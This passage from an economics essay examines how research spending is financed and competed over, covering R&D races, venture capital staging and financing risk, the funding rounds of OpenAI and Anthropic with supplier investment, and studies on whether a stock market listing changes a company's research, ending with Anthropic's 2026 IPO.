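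Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) analyzes a race of this kind, in which each firm pays a sum at the start and the discovery comes at a random time, and finds that too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) adds that competing firms may do research too fast and take too few risks. In *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (see the table), some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that someone succeeds, but competition can produce too much of it. The waste is probably worst in the most exciting fields, because Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2017) shows that, under plausible assumptions, companies crowd into the areas with the highest payoffs.

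Other economists disagree about how general this is. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, find that the number of projects doesn't depend on the number of firms, and that the market does less research than would be best for society. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, model two firms choosing between a traditional method and a new one that may not work. The firms put too much duplicate effort into the new method unless they are equally good at exploiting it or there are no patents.

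Much of the disagreement is about which gains to count as part of the prize. If farmers also gained $300 million from the test, so that it was worth $600 million in all, a third company would be worth having. A crowded race may therefore be worth its cost to society. Investors don't share in the farmers' gain, so the last column of the table is the one that matters to them. An investor who assumes that one company is alone in the race will expect a gain of $90 million, but with four companies in the race the expected gain is $10.3 million.

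A company that loses an R&D race can still earn something by imitating the winner if patents are imperfect, as *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) assumes. This makes entering the race less risky, but it also gives a company a reason to stay out and copy.

Rivals may also hold back, but if the advantage of going first is large, each tries to start just before the other. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modeled two firms that can each pay for a research project or wait while the value of the patent moves up and down. Only one firm can win the patent. In the extreme case, where research succeeds almost at once, the first firm starts as soon as the patent is worth what the research costs, so it makes no profit on average. With a 2 percent interest rate and a patent value that moves 14 percent a year, a firm with no rival would have waited until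 the patent was worth twice as much.

Firms may instead delay research when going first brings a smaller advantage or the future is more uncertain. Each firm knows its rival will respond quickly once it starts, so both wait, possibly for longer than a firm with no rival would. Weeds's 2000 working-paper version compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end and everyone sprints. In the basic model, the first firm loses its advantage once the second starts. If a firm gets better at research by doing it, the advantage lasts and the pressure to go first grows.

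A burst of research spending across an industry isn't good evidence that the research is worth it. The reward for success may have become very valuable, or one company may have raised its spending and the others had to match it.

### Markets where research budgets grow with sales

The companies in the table each spent $60 million, whatever the size of the prize. In some industries, they would spend more as the prize grew. The economist John Sutton developed the theory of such industries in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). A sunk cost is money a company can't get back. Sutton calls it endogenous when companies choose how much to spend as part of competing with each other. Research is an endogenous cost because a company can always spend more on it to make its product better than its rivals', whereas a license to operate costs every company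 the same.

In a simple version of the model, companies sell better or worse versions of the same product, and new ones enter until gross profit just covers research costs. If improving the product by 1 percent raises research costs by 4.5 percent, there will be four companies, whatever the market's size. Each earns a gross profit of one-sixteenth of total sales and spends all of it on research. The table compares this with a market in which every company needs the same $1 billion of research.

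| Total sales in the market | Companies if each needs $1 billion of research | Companies if they compete on research | Research budget of each competing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $160 billion | 12 | 4 | $10 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

In the market on the left, growth makes room for new companies. In the market on the right, the surviving companies raise their budgets as fast as sales grow, so a company that spends only what it earns will fall behind. This is the best theoretical argument for running large losses in a fast-growing market, because the losses pay for one of the few places in it.

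Those places may not be worth much, however. Amodei's prediction that the cost of entry will leave three or four AI companies fits Sutton's theory well. But in this model the survivors only earn back their research spending, so a market with few companies isn't necessarily profitable. Any extra profit has to come from something the model leaves out, such as customers' reluctance to switch.

The escalation also depends on a better product winning customers from rivals. If potato growers have no use for a better wheat test, Larch can't win them by improving it. A market like this splits into many small ones, where companies with modest budgets can survive.

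### Growing from profits instead

A company that grows from its profits in effect chooses to wait. Suppose the last $20 million of Larch's research would add $35 million of gross profit two years later. Doing that research now with investors' money is worth $4.3 million, while doing it next year out of profits is worth $3.6 million if nothing else changes, so the delay costs only $0.7 million. If Larch had to give up shares worth $25 million to raise the $20 million, its existing owners would do better to wait. Outside money is worth raising when a year's delay would cost much more than a year's interest.

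Spending ahead of income has a larger advantage over growing from profits when the research can't be split into small pieces. A company that starts with $10 million, relies only on profits, and earns 50 percent a year on everything it reinvests will need almost six years to reach $100 million. If the smallest useful project costs $100 million, the company can't start it before then.

A profitable company may also have less reason to do the research. Arrow pointed out that a monopolist who replaces its old product loses the profit the old one was making. If the old test earns $10 million a year and a new one would earn $15 million, the monopolist gains $5 million by developing it and a newcomer gains $15 million. Investors may therefore have to pay for research that established companies could easily afford and don't want. (Dasgupta and Stiglitz's paper gives an exception, in which a monopolist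 does the research early to keep newcomers out.)

Spending other people's money can make a company careless. Arrow compared shareholders to insurers, because by taking over the risk they also reduce managers' reason to avoid losses. Pay linked to results helps, but he thought nothing would remove the problem completely. Hitch, in a comment published with Arrow's paper, described the same problem in military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own funds, and those that lost the competition lost their money. Later they competed with drawings and cost estimates, and the government paid for development. The estimates became too optimistic, and the Air Force tended to pick the most optimistic ones. The system changed because a new aircraft had come to cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any company could risk by itself. Companies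 limited to their own profits would have stayed more careful, but they could not have developed these aircraft.

A company that funds itself from its own income also avoids financing risk, the danger that investors turn cautious before its next funding round for reasons unrelated to the company.

Growing from profits does better when customers' needs are still unclear and a small product would reveal them, when a patent already protects the company, or when it serves a niche where scale brings little. It also does better when rivals will copy the results whoever gets there first. Outside money does better when the work is too large to do in pieces and the market will soon belong to whoever has already done it. The company has a good reason to spend ahead of its income if:

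1. the part of its research that the loss pays for is worth more than it costs, at the return investors require and with rivals' spending taken into account;
2. waiting would cost more in lost business than it would save in avoided mistakes, and a smaller experiment couldn't settle the question;
3. the company will keep enough of the value, for long enough, to earn the money back;
4. being early will give it lower costs, customers who stay, or a scale that later rivals can't easily match.

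## How do private investors decide how much research a startup can pay for?

A company that meets all four conditions still needs someone else to agree to pay for the research. Whether Larch can spend the $20 million that its profits don't cover depends on how much outside investors expect the research to earn, and on what they expect other investors to do next year.

### Why banks rarely pay for research

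Larch could ask a bank for the money. If the research worked, the bank would get back only its loan plus interest, however large the success. If the research failed, the bank could lose most of the loan. A lender making one-year loans to projects with a one-in-four chance of success, where the failures repay nothing, has to charge 300 percent interest to break even.

A lender also has little to seize if a research startup can't repay. Half or more of research spending goes on the wages of scientists and engineers, as Hall and Lerner (2009) point out in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, and a bank can't sell what those people know the way it can sell a repossessed packing machine. Loans also need regular repayments, which take money from research that has to run at a steady level to be productive. Companies that had to refinance their debts during the 2008 financial crisis cut research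 and development more than others did. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found in *Research and/or Development?* that those cuts came almost entirely out of basic and applied research.

Inventors also know more about their startups than investors do. Suppose half of startups are worth $100 million and half are worth $20 million, and investors can't tell them apart. Investors will offer the average, $60 million, for any of them. The owners of the better startups refuse, investors notice that only the worse ones accept, and the offer falls to $20 million. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American word for a bad used car. A startup could explain its idea in full to prove its worth, but a rival might then copy it.

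Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new companies pay considerably more for outside money than for their own. For large companies the evidence is mixed, though they too prefer to fund research from profits.

### A few wins pay for many failures

Venture capital funds buy shares, so a single success can pay them hundreds of times what they put in. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at every US startup that received its first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss to their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but this small group brought in about half of all the money returned. (Kerr and colleagues had to estimate what many of the failed or sold companies were worth, but other reasonable estimates gave similar results.)

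In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 the stake was worth over $4 billion. Sequoia could have lost all its money on 199 other investments of the same size and still come out about $1.5 billion ahead. Bessemer, another well-known firm, turned down a chance to meet Google's founders.

Even good investors can't pick such companies in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion, including the scores its partners gave each startup when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, and startups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. The partners' judgment may still have been useful, because they had already rejected the startups they thought hopeless. But they had to learn which of the remaining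 startups were good by paying for some of the work.

### The right to stop

Suppose a startup wants $100 million to develop a drug for a cattle disease. The drug has a 10 percent chance of working and would be worth $800 million if it did. On average, investors would get back $80 million and lose $20 million, so they should refuse.

Now suppose the startup can first run a trial on a small herd for $40 million and needs the other $60 million only if the trial succeeds. One trial in four succeeds, and after a successful trial the drug has a 40 percent chance of working, so the overall chance is still 10 percent. (The example leaves out discounting.)

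| Outcome | Chance | Gain or loss if investors pay everything at once ($ million) | Gain or loss if they pay in two stages ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial fails | 75% | −100 | −40 |
| The trial succeeds but the drug doesn't work | 15% | −100 | −100 |
| The drug works | 10% | +700 | +700 |
| Average | | −20 | +25 |

The drug is no more likely to work than before. The $45 million improvement comes entirely from the $60 million that investors keep in the three cases out of four when the trial fails. Kerr and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of paying $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. But if one in ten such projects would pass an early test, and passing raises the chance of success to 10 percent, investors should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test.

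Venture capital funds pay startups in rounds so that they can stop funding a company. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with few physical assets and a lot of research, where banks are least useful. Early-stage companies also received less money per round. Funds often want a new investor to join each round, so that someone who hasn't already invested judges the company. Large corporations find it harder to stop funding a project, partly because its managers' careers depend on it.

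Funding research in stages works only if the early steps are cheap and informative. TerraPower, a nuclear startup backed by Bill Gates, can simulate its reactor on supercomputers to learn whether the design works, which once would have required building a plant for several billion dollars. Makers of biofuel and solar panels usually have to build at full scale to show that their costs are low enough. Venture funds invested heavily in these companies for a short time and then mostly stopped. Drug research is also slow and expensive, but a small company can sell a promising drug to a large one after an early trial, so its investors don't have to pay for the later trials. Investors therefore favor research that a startup can divide into affordable steps, which may not be the most valuable research.

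### Financing risk

When investors pay in stages, the cattle-drug startup may run a successful trial and then find that nobody is offering the $60 million it needs that year. If investors think there is a 20 percent chance of this, and the startup would be worth nothing without its second round, their average gain falls from $25 million to $12 million. If the chance is above about 38 percent, they shouldn't pay for the trial, even though the science and the market for the drug are the same.

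*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) shows how this financing risk can arise even if every investor is rational. In its model, a company needs the same sum each year until it finds a buyer or fails. If the values in the paper's charts are read as millions of dollars, that sum is $100 million. Each year the company has a 50 percent chance of finding a buyer, a 20 percent chance of failing and a 30 percent chance of needing another $100 million. Investors want a return of 10 percent a year. A buyer will pay $300 million if the company could raise more money elsewhere, but only $100 million if it couldn't, because the company then has to accept a low offer.

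If money is always available, the company has a net present value of $50 million. But suppose the funding market can be open or closed, and has an 80 percent chance of staying as it is from one year to the next. In an open market, the average price a buyer will pay next year is $260 million, and the company's value V today solves

V = (0.5 × 260 + 0.3 × 0.8 × V) ÷ 1.1 − 100,

which gives $23 million. In a closed market the average price is $140 million, and the value is

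(0.5 × 140 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 23) ÷ 1.1 − 100 = −$35 million.

The same company can be worth funding in one year and not in another. When the market is closed, each investor is right to refuse because the others are refusing too. Some companies are good enough to raise money in any market and some never raise any, but for those in between it depends on the market.

A startup can protect itself by raising more at once, but its investors then give up some of their right to stop. If the cattle-drug startup received the whole $100 million at the start and spent it regardless, a closed market could not hurt it, but its investors would again lose $20 million on average. In the model, a richer investor removes the risk of a closed market only if that investor could pay for every future round. An investor with enough for two rounds faces the same choice as everyone else when the second round comes, and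 refuses for the same reason. Paying for every round takes $50 million for a company that needs $5 million a year, if the money set aside earns a 10 percent return.

Experimental companies suffer most from financing risk because they gain the most from being able to stop and they need to return to investors often. When investors expect money to become scarce, they therefore move toward safer startups. Money becomes scarce quite often. Hall and Lerner describe a tenfold rise in yearly investment in US venture funds in the early 1980s, a decline from 1987 to 1991, and another rise and fall between 1996 and 2003.

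### Research budgets in good and bad years

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, measured how much the supply of money affects research at companies already on the stock market. They related the research spending of US high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004 to each company's cash flow and share sales, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected a whole industry in a given year. Young companies spent more on research when their cash flow or share sales rose, while mature companies' research spending hardly changed. The effect on young companies was large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the 1990s boom in research spending.

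But cash and research might also rise together because a company whose products suddenly sell better has both more cash and more reason to improve them. Hall and Lerner raise this objection to all studies that link research to cash flow, and controlling for industry only partly solves the problem. The contrast between young and mature companies supports the financing explanation, because mature companies also respond to demand but can usually pay for research from their profits.

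The best evidence on startups comes from *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013). Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They divided the quarters in each of three periods into busy ones, when funds backed an above-average number of new startups, and quiet ones.

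| | First funded in a busy quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Reached the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Of those, average value when they listed | $376 million | $200 million |
| Of those, patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Of those, citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups from busy quarters failed more often, but the few that reached the stock market were worth more and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The gap in value is smaller in a fairer comparison, between companies in the same industry that listed in the same year. In that comparison, startups from a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) were worth about $54 million more than those from a fairly quiet one (the 25th percentile).

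Risky ideas may attract money, or plentiful money may make investors willing to try risky ideas. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but pension funds and university endowments often set aside one amount for buyout and venture funds together. Venture funds can therefore receive more money for reasons unrelated to the available startups. The effects were larger when the researchers used only the variation in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising. Their method assumes that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky startup ideas will be up to two years later. This is reasonable, though general optimism about technology could affect both.

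In recessions, venture investors fund fewer early-stage startups, and venture-backed companies produce fewer highly cited patents relative to other patent holders. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched venture deals to 2.68 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30 percent and the amount invested in them by 39 percent, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. A patent from a venture-backed company was normally 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most cited 1 percent, but only twice as likely in recessions. Early-stage companies accounted for the whole decline. Individual companies didn't produce worse patents in recessions, so the likeliest explanation is that investors chose less inventive startups to fund.

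Two other findings suggest that scarce money was part of the cause. Early-stage companies that raised money in the six months before a recession kept up the quality of their patents, although they faced the same economy as the others. The mix of industries that venture funds invested in also changed little, whereas a fall in demand should have hurt consumer goods more than biotechnology. In a later version of the paper, Howell and colleagues report that the effect came mainly from early-stage investments in startup hubs.

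### Useful experiments or waste?

Startups funded in busy quarters for venture capital failed more often, but the survivors were better than those funded in quieter quarters. If investors were simply funding worse companies during booms, the survivors should have been worse too. This favors the view that during booms, investors fund experiments they would otherwise refuse.

Hall and Lerner report that when the money flowing into venture funds doubled, startup valuations rose by 7 to 21 percent, but the share of investments that succeeded didn't change significantly. This points toward waste, because investors seemed to be paying more for the same thing. For example, a startup raising $20 million sells 20 percent of itself at a valuation of $100 million but only 16.5 percent at $121 million, so its investors get a smaller stake for funding the same research.

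Customers and other inventors may benefit from a boom's experiments even when the investors overpaid. The evidence is less encouraging for the investors. The $54 million gain in value is about 17 percent of the average value at listing, and the lower chance of listing roughly cancels it out. Startups funded in busy quarters had also raised more money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that experienced investors had much larger successes in busy markets than in quiet ones, while less experienced investors' successes were no larger. They suspect that only the experienced investors made money on their riskier bets.

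### The private rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic

These studies cover startups that raised millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million. According to Kerr and colleagues, all US venture firms invested a total of $22 billion in 2,749 companies in 2010. OpenAI raised nearly twice as much in one round in March 2025. The table shows five of the rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2025 and early 2026. The valuation is the value of the whole company, including the new money, at the price of the new shares.

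| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |

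Investors' expectations largely determined how much research these companies could afford. In February 2026 Anthropic sold about 8 percent of itself for $30 billion. At the price investors had paid eleven months earlier, raising the same sum would have meant selling about 34 percent. The higher price reflected investors' mood but also Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from an annual rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion.

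Investors were paying for profits that OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect for several years. In November 2025, long before the companies' accounts became known, The Wall Street Journal reported the forecasts they had given investors that summer. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit in 2030. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was forecasting revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030.

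An investor who bought at a valuation of $852 billion and wants a return of 20 percent a year needs OpenAI to be worth about $1.8 trillion after four years. If later rounds sell another fifth of the company, it needs to be worth $2.2 trillion, or nearly eight times the revenue OpenAI forecast. A company that is still growing fast and has begun to make money could be worth that much, but this leaves little room for the forecast to be wrong.

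Investors in these rounds also pay in stages. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led OpenAI's 2025 round, could cut its investment by $20 billion if OpenAI failed to change its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change in October. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in 2026, $35 billion depended on later conditions. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google would invest $10 billion in Anthropic and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

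Still, staging protects these investors less than it protected the backers of the cattle drug, because a lab's later steps cost much more than its early ones. In Amodei's example of three models, the last one takes 90 percent of the money. Investors who stop after a disappointing $10 billion model have already paid for it, and they could learn little from the success of the $100 million model about whether the $10 billion one would be profitable.

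Financing risk is also harder to insure against. Under the rule in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a lab that needs $70 billion a year is safe only with a backer who can set aside $700 billion. It helps OpenAI and Anthropic that late-stage deals held up fairly well in past recessions, but we can't tell from those recessions whether investors would keep funding companies that need this much money. A stock market listing, which Anthropic has pursued in 2026, gives a company access to a much larger pool of money, though its share price can change every day.

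### When the investor is also the supplier

Much of the money in these rounds came from companies that sell computing to the labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out data centers, and Nvidia makes many of the chips inside them. Amazon and Nvidia together provided $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic, in turn, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

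A supplier can afford to pay more for a lab's shares than an ordinary fund can. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to produce. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back as revenue, so it has spent $3 billion overall. If the lab would otherwise have bought nothing, the deal pays off as long as the shares end up worth more than $3 billion. A fund that bought the same shares at the same price would need them to be worth more than $10 billion.

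But if the lab or another customer would have bought the chips anyway, the chip maker would have made that $7 billion profit without investing. The shares then have to be worth $10 billion to the chip maker too. This reason for a supplier to invest in its customers therefore weakens as demand for chips grows.

Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he thinks are overvalued, compared Nvidia to Lucent, which made telephone equipment and lent its customers money to buy it during the 1990s boom. Lucent lost heavily when many of those customers failed. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cloud companies' investment agreements required AI developers to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own services.

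Nvidia replied to the comparison in a November 2025 note to financial analysts, saying that it doesn't rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue. Its $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about 14 percent of its $216 billion in sales for the financial year to January 2026, so even if OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, most of Nvidia's sales would have come from elsewhere. Amodei defended the principle of such deals in December 2025, arguing that a supplier has cash and wants to sell, while a lab expects the revenue to pay for the machines but doesn't have it yet. He added that a company could overextend itself by making too many of these deals.

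Suppliers' investments in AI labs cover only a small part of what the labs have agreed to buy from them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which agreed to buy more than $100 billion of services from Amazon over ten years. Most of the payment therefore has to come from the labs' customers or from other investors. If it doesn't, the labs will have trouble meeting their compute commitments, and the suppliers will lose sales just as their shares in the labs lose value.

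Supplier investment also weakens two of the safeguards of staged financing. A new outside investor usually provides an independent check on the share price, but a supplier that profits from a lab's spending has reasons to accept a high price. Other investors in OpenAI's 2026 round paid the same price, which is some reassurance. A supplier that stops funding a lab may also lose one of its largest customers, so it has a reason to keep investing after a disappointing result, when an ordinary fund would stop.

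## Do public shareholders push a company to spend less on research?

Listing on a stock exchange gives a company access to much more money, but requires it to publish its results every three months. Executives have long complained that this makes them cut useful research to make the next quarter look good. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may do this even if investors see through it every time. Many economists used to dismiss the complaint, reasoning that managers would not bother if investors could see through the cuts.

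### Cutting research without fooling anyone

Suppose Larch has listed its shares, and its managers could cancel a small research project. Canceling would save $1 million this year but reduce next year's profit by $1.5 million. At a 20 percent return, the lost profit is worth $1.25 million today, so canceling would make Larch's owners $0.25 million poorer. Investors see Larch's profit, but they can't see whether the managers canceled the project.

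Investors also can't tell how much of a rise in profit will last. If they have learned to treat half of any surprise as permanent, an extra $1 million this year makes them expect another $0.5 million every year from now on. At a 20 percent discount rate, that is worth $2.5 million, so the value of Larch's shares rises by that much.

Managers who never sell their shares gain nothing from the higher price, so they keep the project. But suppose the managers own the whole company and are about to sell 10 percent of it. Larch pays out its profit, so they collect the extra $1 million, and they get $0.25 million more for the shares they sell. They bear only 90 percent of next year's loss, and their share of it is $1.125 million in today's money. Canceling the project gains them $0.125 million overall, so they cancel it.

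Investors know that managers think this way, so when Larch reports its profit, they subtract the $1 million they assume the managers have added, and on average they pay the right price for the shares. But if an honest manager keeps the project, Larch's profit will be $1 million below what investors expected. They will conclude that the business has weakened, and the shares will lose $2.5 million in value. So the managers cancel the project, and Larch's owners end up $0.25 million poorer even though nobody is deceived. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each act sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

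In the full model, managers cancel every hidden project that returns less than

(1 + r) × (1 + w × a ÷ r) ÷ (1 − w) − 1.

The cost of capital is r, and w is the weight managers give to today's share price, such as 10 percent if they are about to sell 10 percent of their shares. The last term, a, is the part of a profit surprise that investors treat as permanent. The table gives the lowest return managers will accept when r is 20 percent.

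| Weight on today's share price (w) | Investors treat 10% of a surprise as permanent | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| 25% | 80% | 160% | 240% |

These rates are too high to take literally, but the table shows which companies should feel the most pressure. Managers care more about today's share price if they fear a takeover, which would force them to sell, or if the company will soon have to issue new shares, and less if it has plenty of cash. Investors read little into current profit when a startup's future depends on an unfinished product. A money manager told Stein the joke among analysts of high-tech startups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors read more into current profit when a company has steady products.

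The model applies only to spending that investors can't see. Stein expected managers not to cut the spending that shows most clearly in the accounts, such as new factories. Research is only partly visible, because US companies report their total research spending on its own line, but investors can't tell from it whether a canceled project was any good.

Stein's own case study, the chip maker Analog Devices, gives mixed evidence. In the early 1980s it invested in small technology companies, whose losses did not reduce its reported profit. After an accounting change in 1985, those losses did reduce it, and the company's investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But its spending on in-house research, which had reduced its profit all along, kept growing as a share of sales.

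The economist Michael Jensen argued the opposite, that shareholder pressure mostly stops managers from wasting money on projects they like. He also cited evidence that share prices rise when companies announce more investment, which suggested to him that managers who want a high price have no reason to invest too little. Stein answers that investors will welcome a new project if they know that managers approve only exceptional ones. If Larch's managers reject every project that returns less than 67 percent, any project they approve must return at least that much. So the rise in share prices is consistent with both views.

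### What executives admit to

Most executives say they would cut spending to meet a profit target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 finance executives. The quarterly earnings targets they cared about most were the result for the same quarter a year earlier and the figure analysts expected. Among the 312 respondents at companies known to be listed, 80 percent said they would reduce spending on research, advertising and maintenance to reach a target. The survey asked about all three in a single question, so we can't tell how many would cut research itself. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

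Graham and colleagues also described a project that returns 16 percent at a company whose cost of capital is 12 percent. Doing the project takes 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share, and analysts expect $1.90. If the company would still earn exactly $1.90, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the project would push earnings from $1.90 down to $1.80, the average chance was 59 percent. The target therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points. (The 2004 working paper describes this as 41 percent of managers refusing the project, but the figures are average probabilities.)

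The finance chief of one research-heavy company said it postpones or drops research projects it believes are worth doing if earnings look likely to fall below the range it has told investors to expect. If earnings come in above the range, it spends the surplus on research.

A short delay may not cost much. If the 16 percent project costs $1 million and pays off after a year, starting it three months late costs the owners only about $1,000, as long as the opportunity is still there, which it may not be in a research race.

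Only about a tenth of the executives responded to the survey, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. But Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because few people would exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company. Executives at technology companies were more likely than others to say they would give up the project. Most of the interviewed companies that had stopped giving investors earnings forecasts had been losing money for several quarters, which fits the joke that Stein heard.

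### What happened to companies that listed

Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their research might look worse afterwards whatever their shareholders did. Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) addresses this by comparing companies that completed an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so the paper uses only the part of the decision that depended on the Nasdaq stock index in the weeks after filing. A fall in the index makes companies call off their listings, and almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. But a fall shouldn't affect what companies invent years later.

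Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, summarizes results from nearly 2,000 companies and 40,000 patents. In the five years after companies listed, the average quality of their patents, measured by how often other patents cited them, fell by about 40 percent compared with companies that stayed private. (Bernstein's 2011 working paper reported a 50 percent fall.) Inventors at listed companies were about 18 percent more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent.

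Listed companies bought more technology instead. According to *Does Innovation Die When A Firm Goes Public?*, a summary of the study, a newly listed company had a 10 percent chance of acquiring an outside patent in its first year, compared with 2 percent for a company that stayed private. Within five years, about 30 percent of the listed company's patents came from acquisitions.

Part of this decline probably has a cause other than shareholder pressure, since inventors who become rich when their company lists have less reason to stay. But the decline was much larger at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board. Such chief executives usually have less protection from investors, so we would expect this difference if shareholder pressure mattered.

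Bernstein measured patents, not budgets, so his results do not show that listed companies spend less on research. They suggest that these companies do less ambitious research themselves and buy more research from others. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, similarly found that from 1997 to 2008 listed companies' patents built more on existing knowledge, while those of private companies explored more widely. They attributed this largely to the shorter horizons of stock market investors.

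*Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, comes closest to testing Stein's prediction about spending. It matches listed US companies with similar private ones and finds that the listed companies invested less overall and raised investment less when opportunities improved. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to current earnings.

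### Evidence that listing helps research

Other economists have found that listed companies spend more on research. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of US corporate tax returns. It found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical things such as machines, but listed companies spent roughly 50 percent more on research, relative to their assets, than comparable private ones.

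That difference could arise because companies with large research plans choose to list. In an earlier version of their paper, Feldman and colleagues followed the same companies over time and found that they put more of their investment into research after listing and less after going private again. This rules out fixed differences between companies as the explanation, but a company might still list because it is about to expand its research. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), by three of the same researchers, Kawano, Patel and Rao, concluded that making it harder for companies to raise money on public markets might reduce research in the US.

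Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial dependence and innovation*, found that the benefit of listing depends on whether a company needs outside money. In industries where companies invest more than their business brings in, listed companies spent more on research than similar private ones and produced more and better patents. In industries where companies can pay for their investments themselves, listed companies did no better than private ones.

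In one of several checks, Acharya and Xu compared companies that withdrew an IPO and later completed one with companies that withdrew and never listed. In industries that needed outside money, the companies that eventually listed increased their research and produced more original patents. The result also held when Acharya and Xu left out companies that had made acquisitions, so buying other people's inventions doesn't fully explain it.

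### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Feldman and colleagues measured how much companies spend on research, and Bernstein measured how original the results are. A company could use its new shareholders' money to double its research budget, but its patents would become less original if it spent most of the increase on improving the products it already has.

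Acharya and Xu also found that listed companies in industries that need outside money are less likely to cut real spending to improve their earnings. In Stein's model, a company that will soon have to sell more shares should be under more pressure, but investors in those industries may also learn less from current earnings, which reduces the pressure. In the table, a startup that puts a 25 percent weight on its share price, but whose investors learn little from its profits, accepts projects that return 80 percent. A mature company with a weight of only 10 percent and very informative profits requires 93 percent.

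Acharya and Xu found that patents improved with listing where money was short, but Bernstein found that they got worse at technology companies, many of which were presumably short of money too. The two studies made different comparisons, since Bernstein's private companies had been strong enough to file for a listing and may have found money elsewhere. A company probably does more research after listing if it couldn't pay for that research privately, but one that could have continued with private money may gain little and lose some of its best researchers.

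Most frontier labs need outside money. When they become profitable, investors will be able to hold them to earnings targets, and the pressure to spend less on research should increase.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. Two days before trading began, it had estimated a price of $70 to $78. The shares opened on Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

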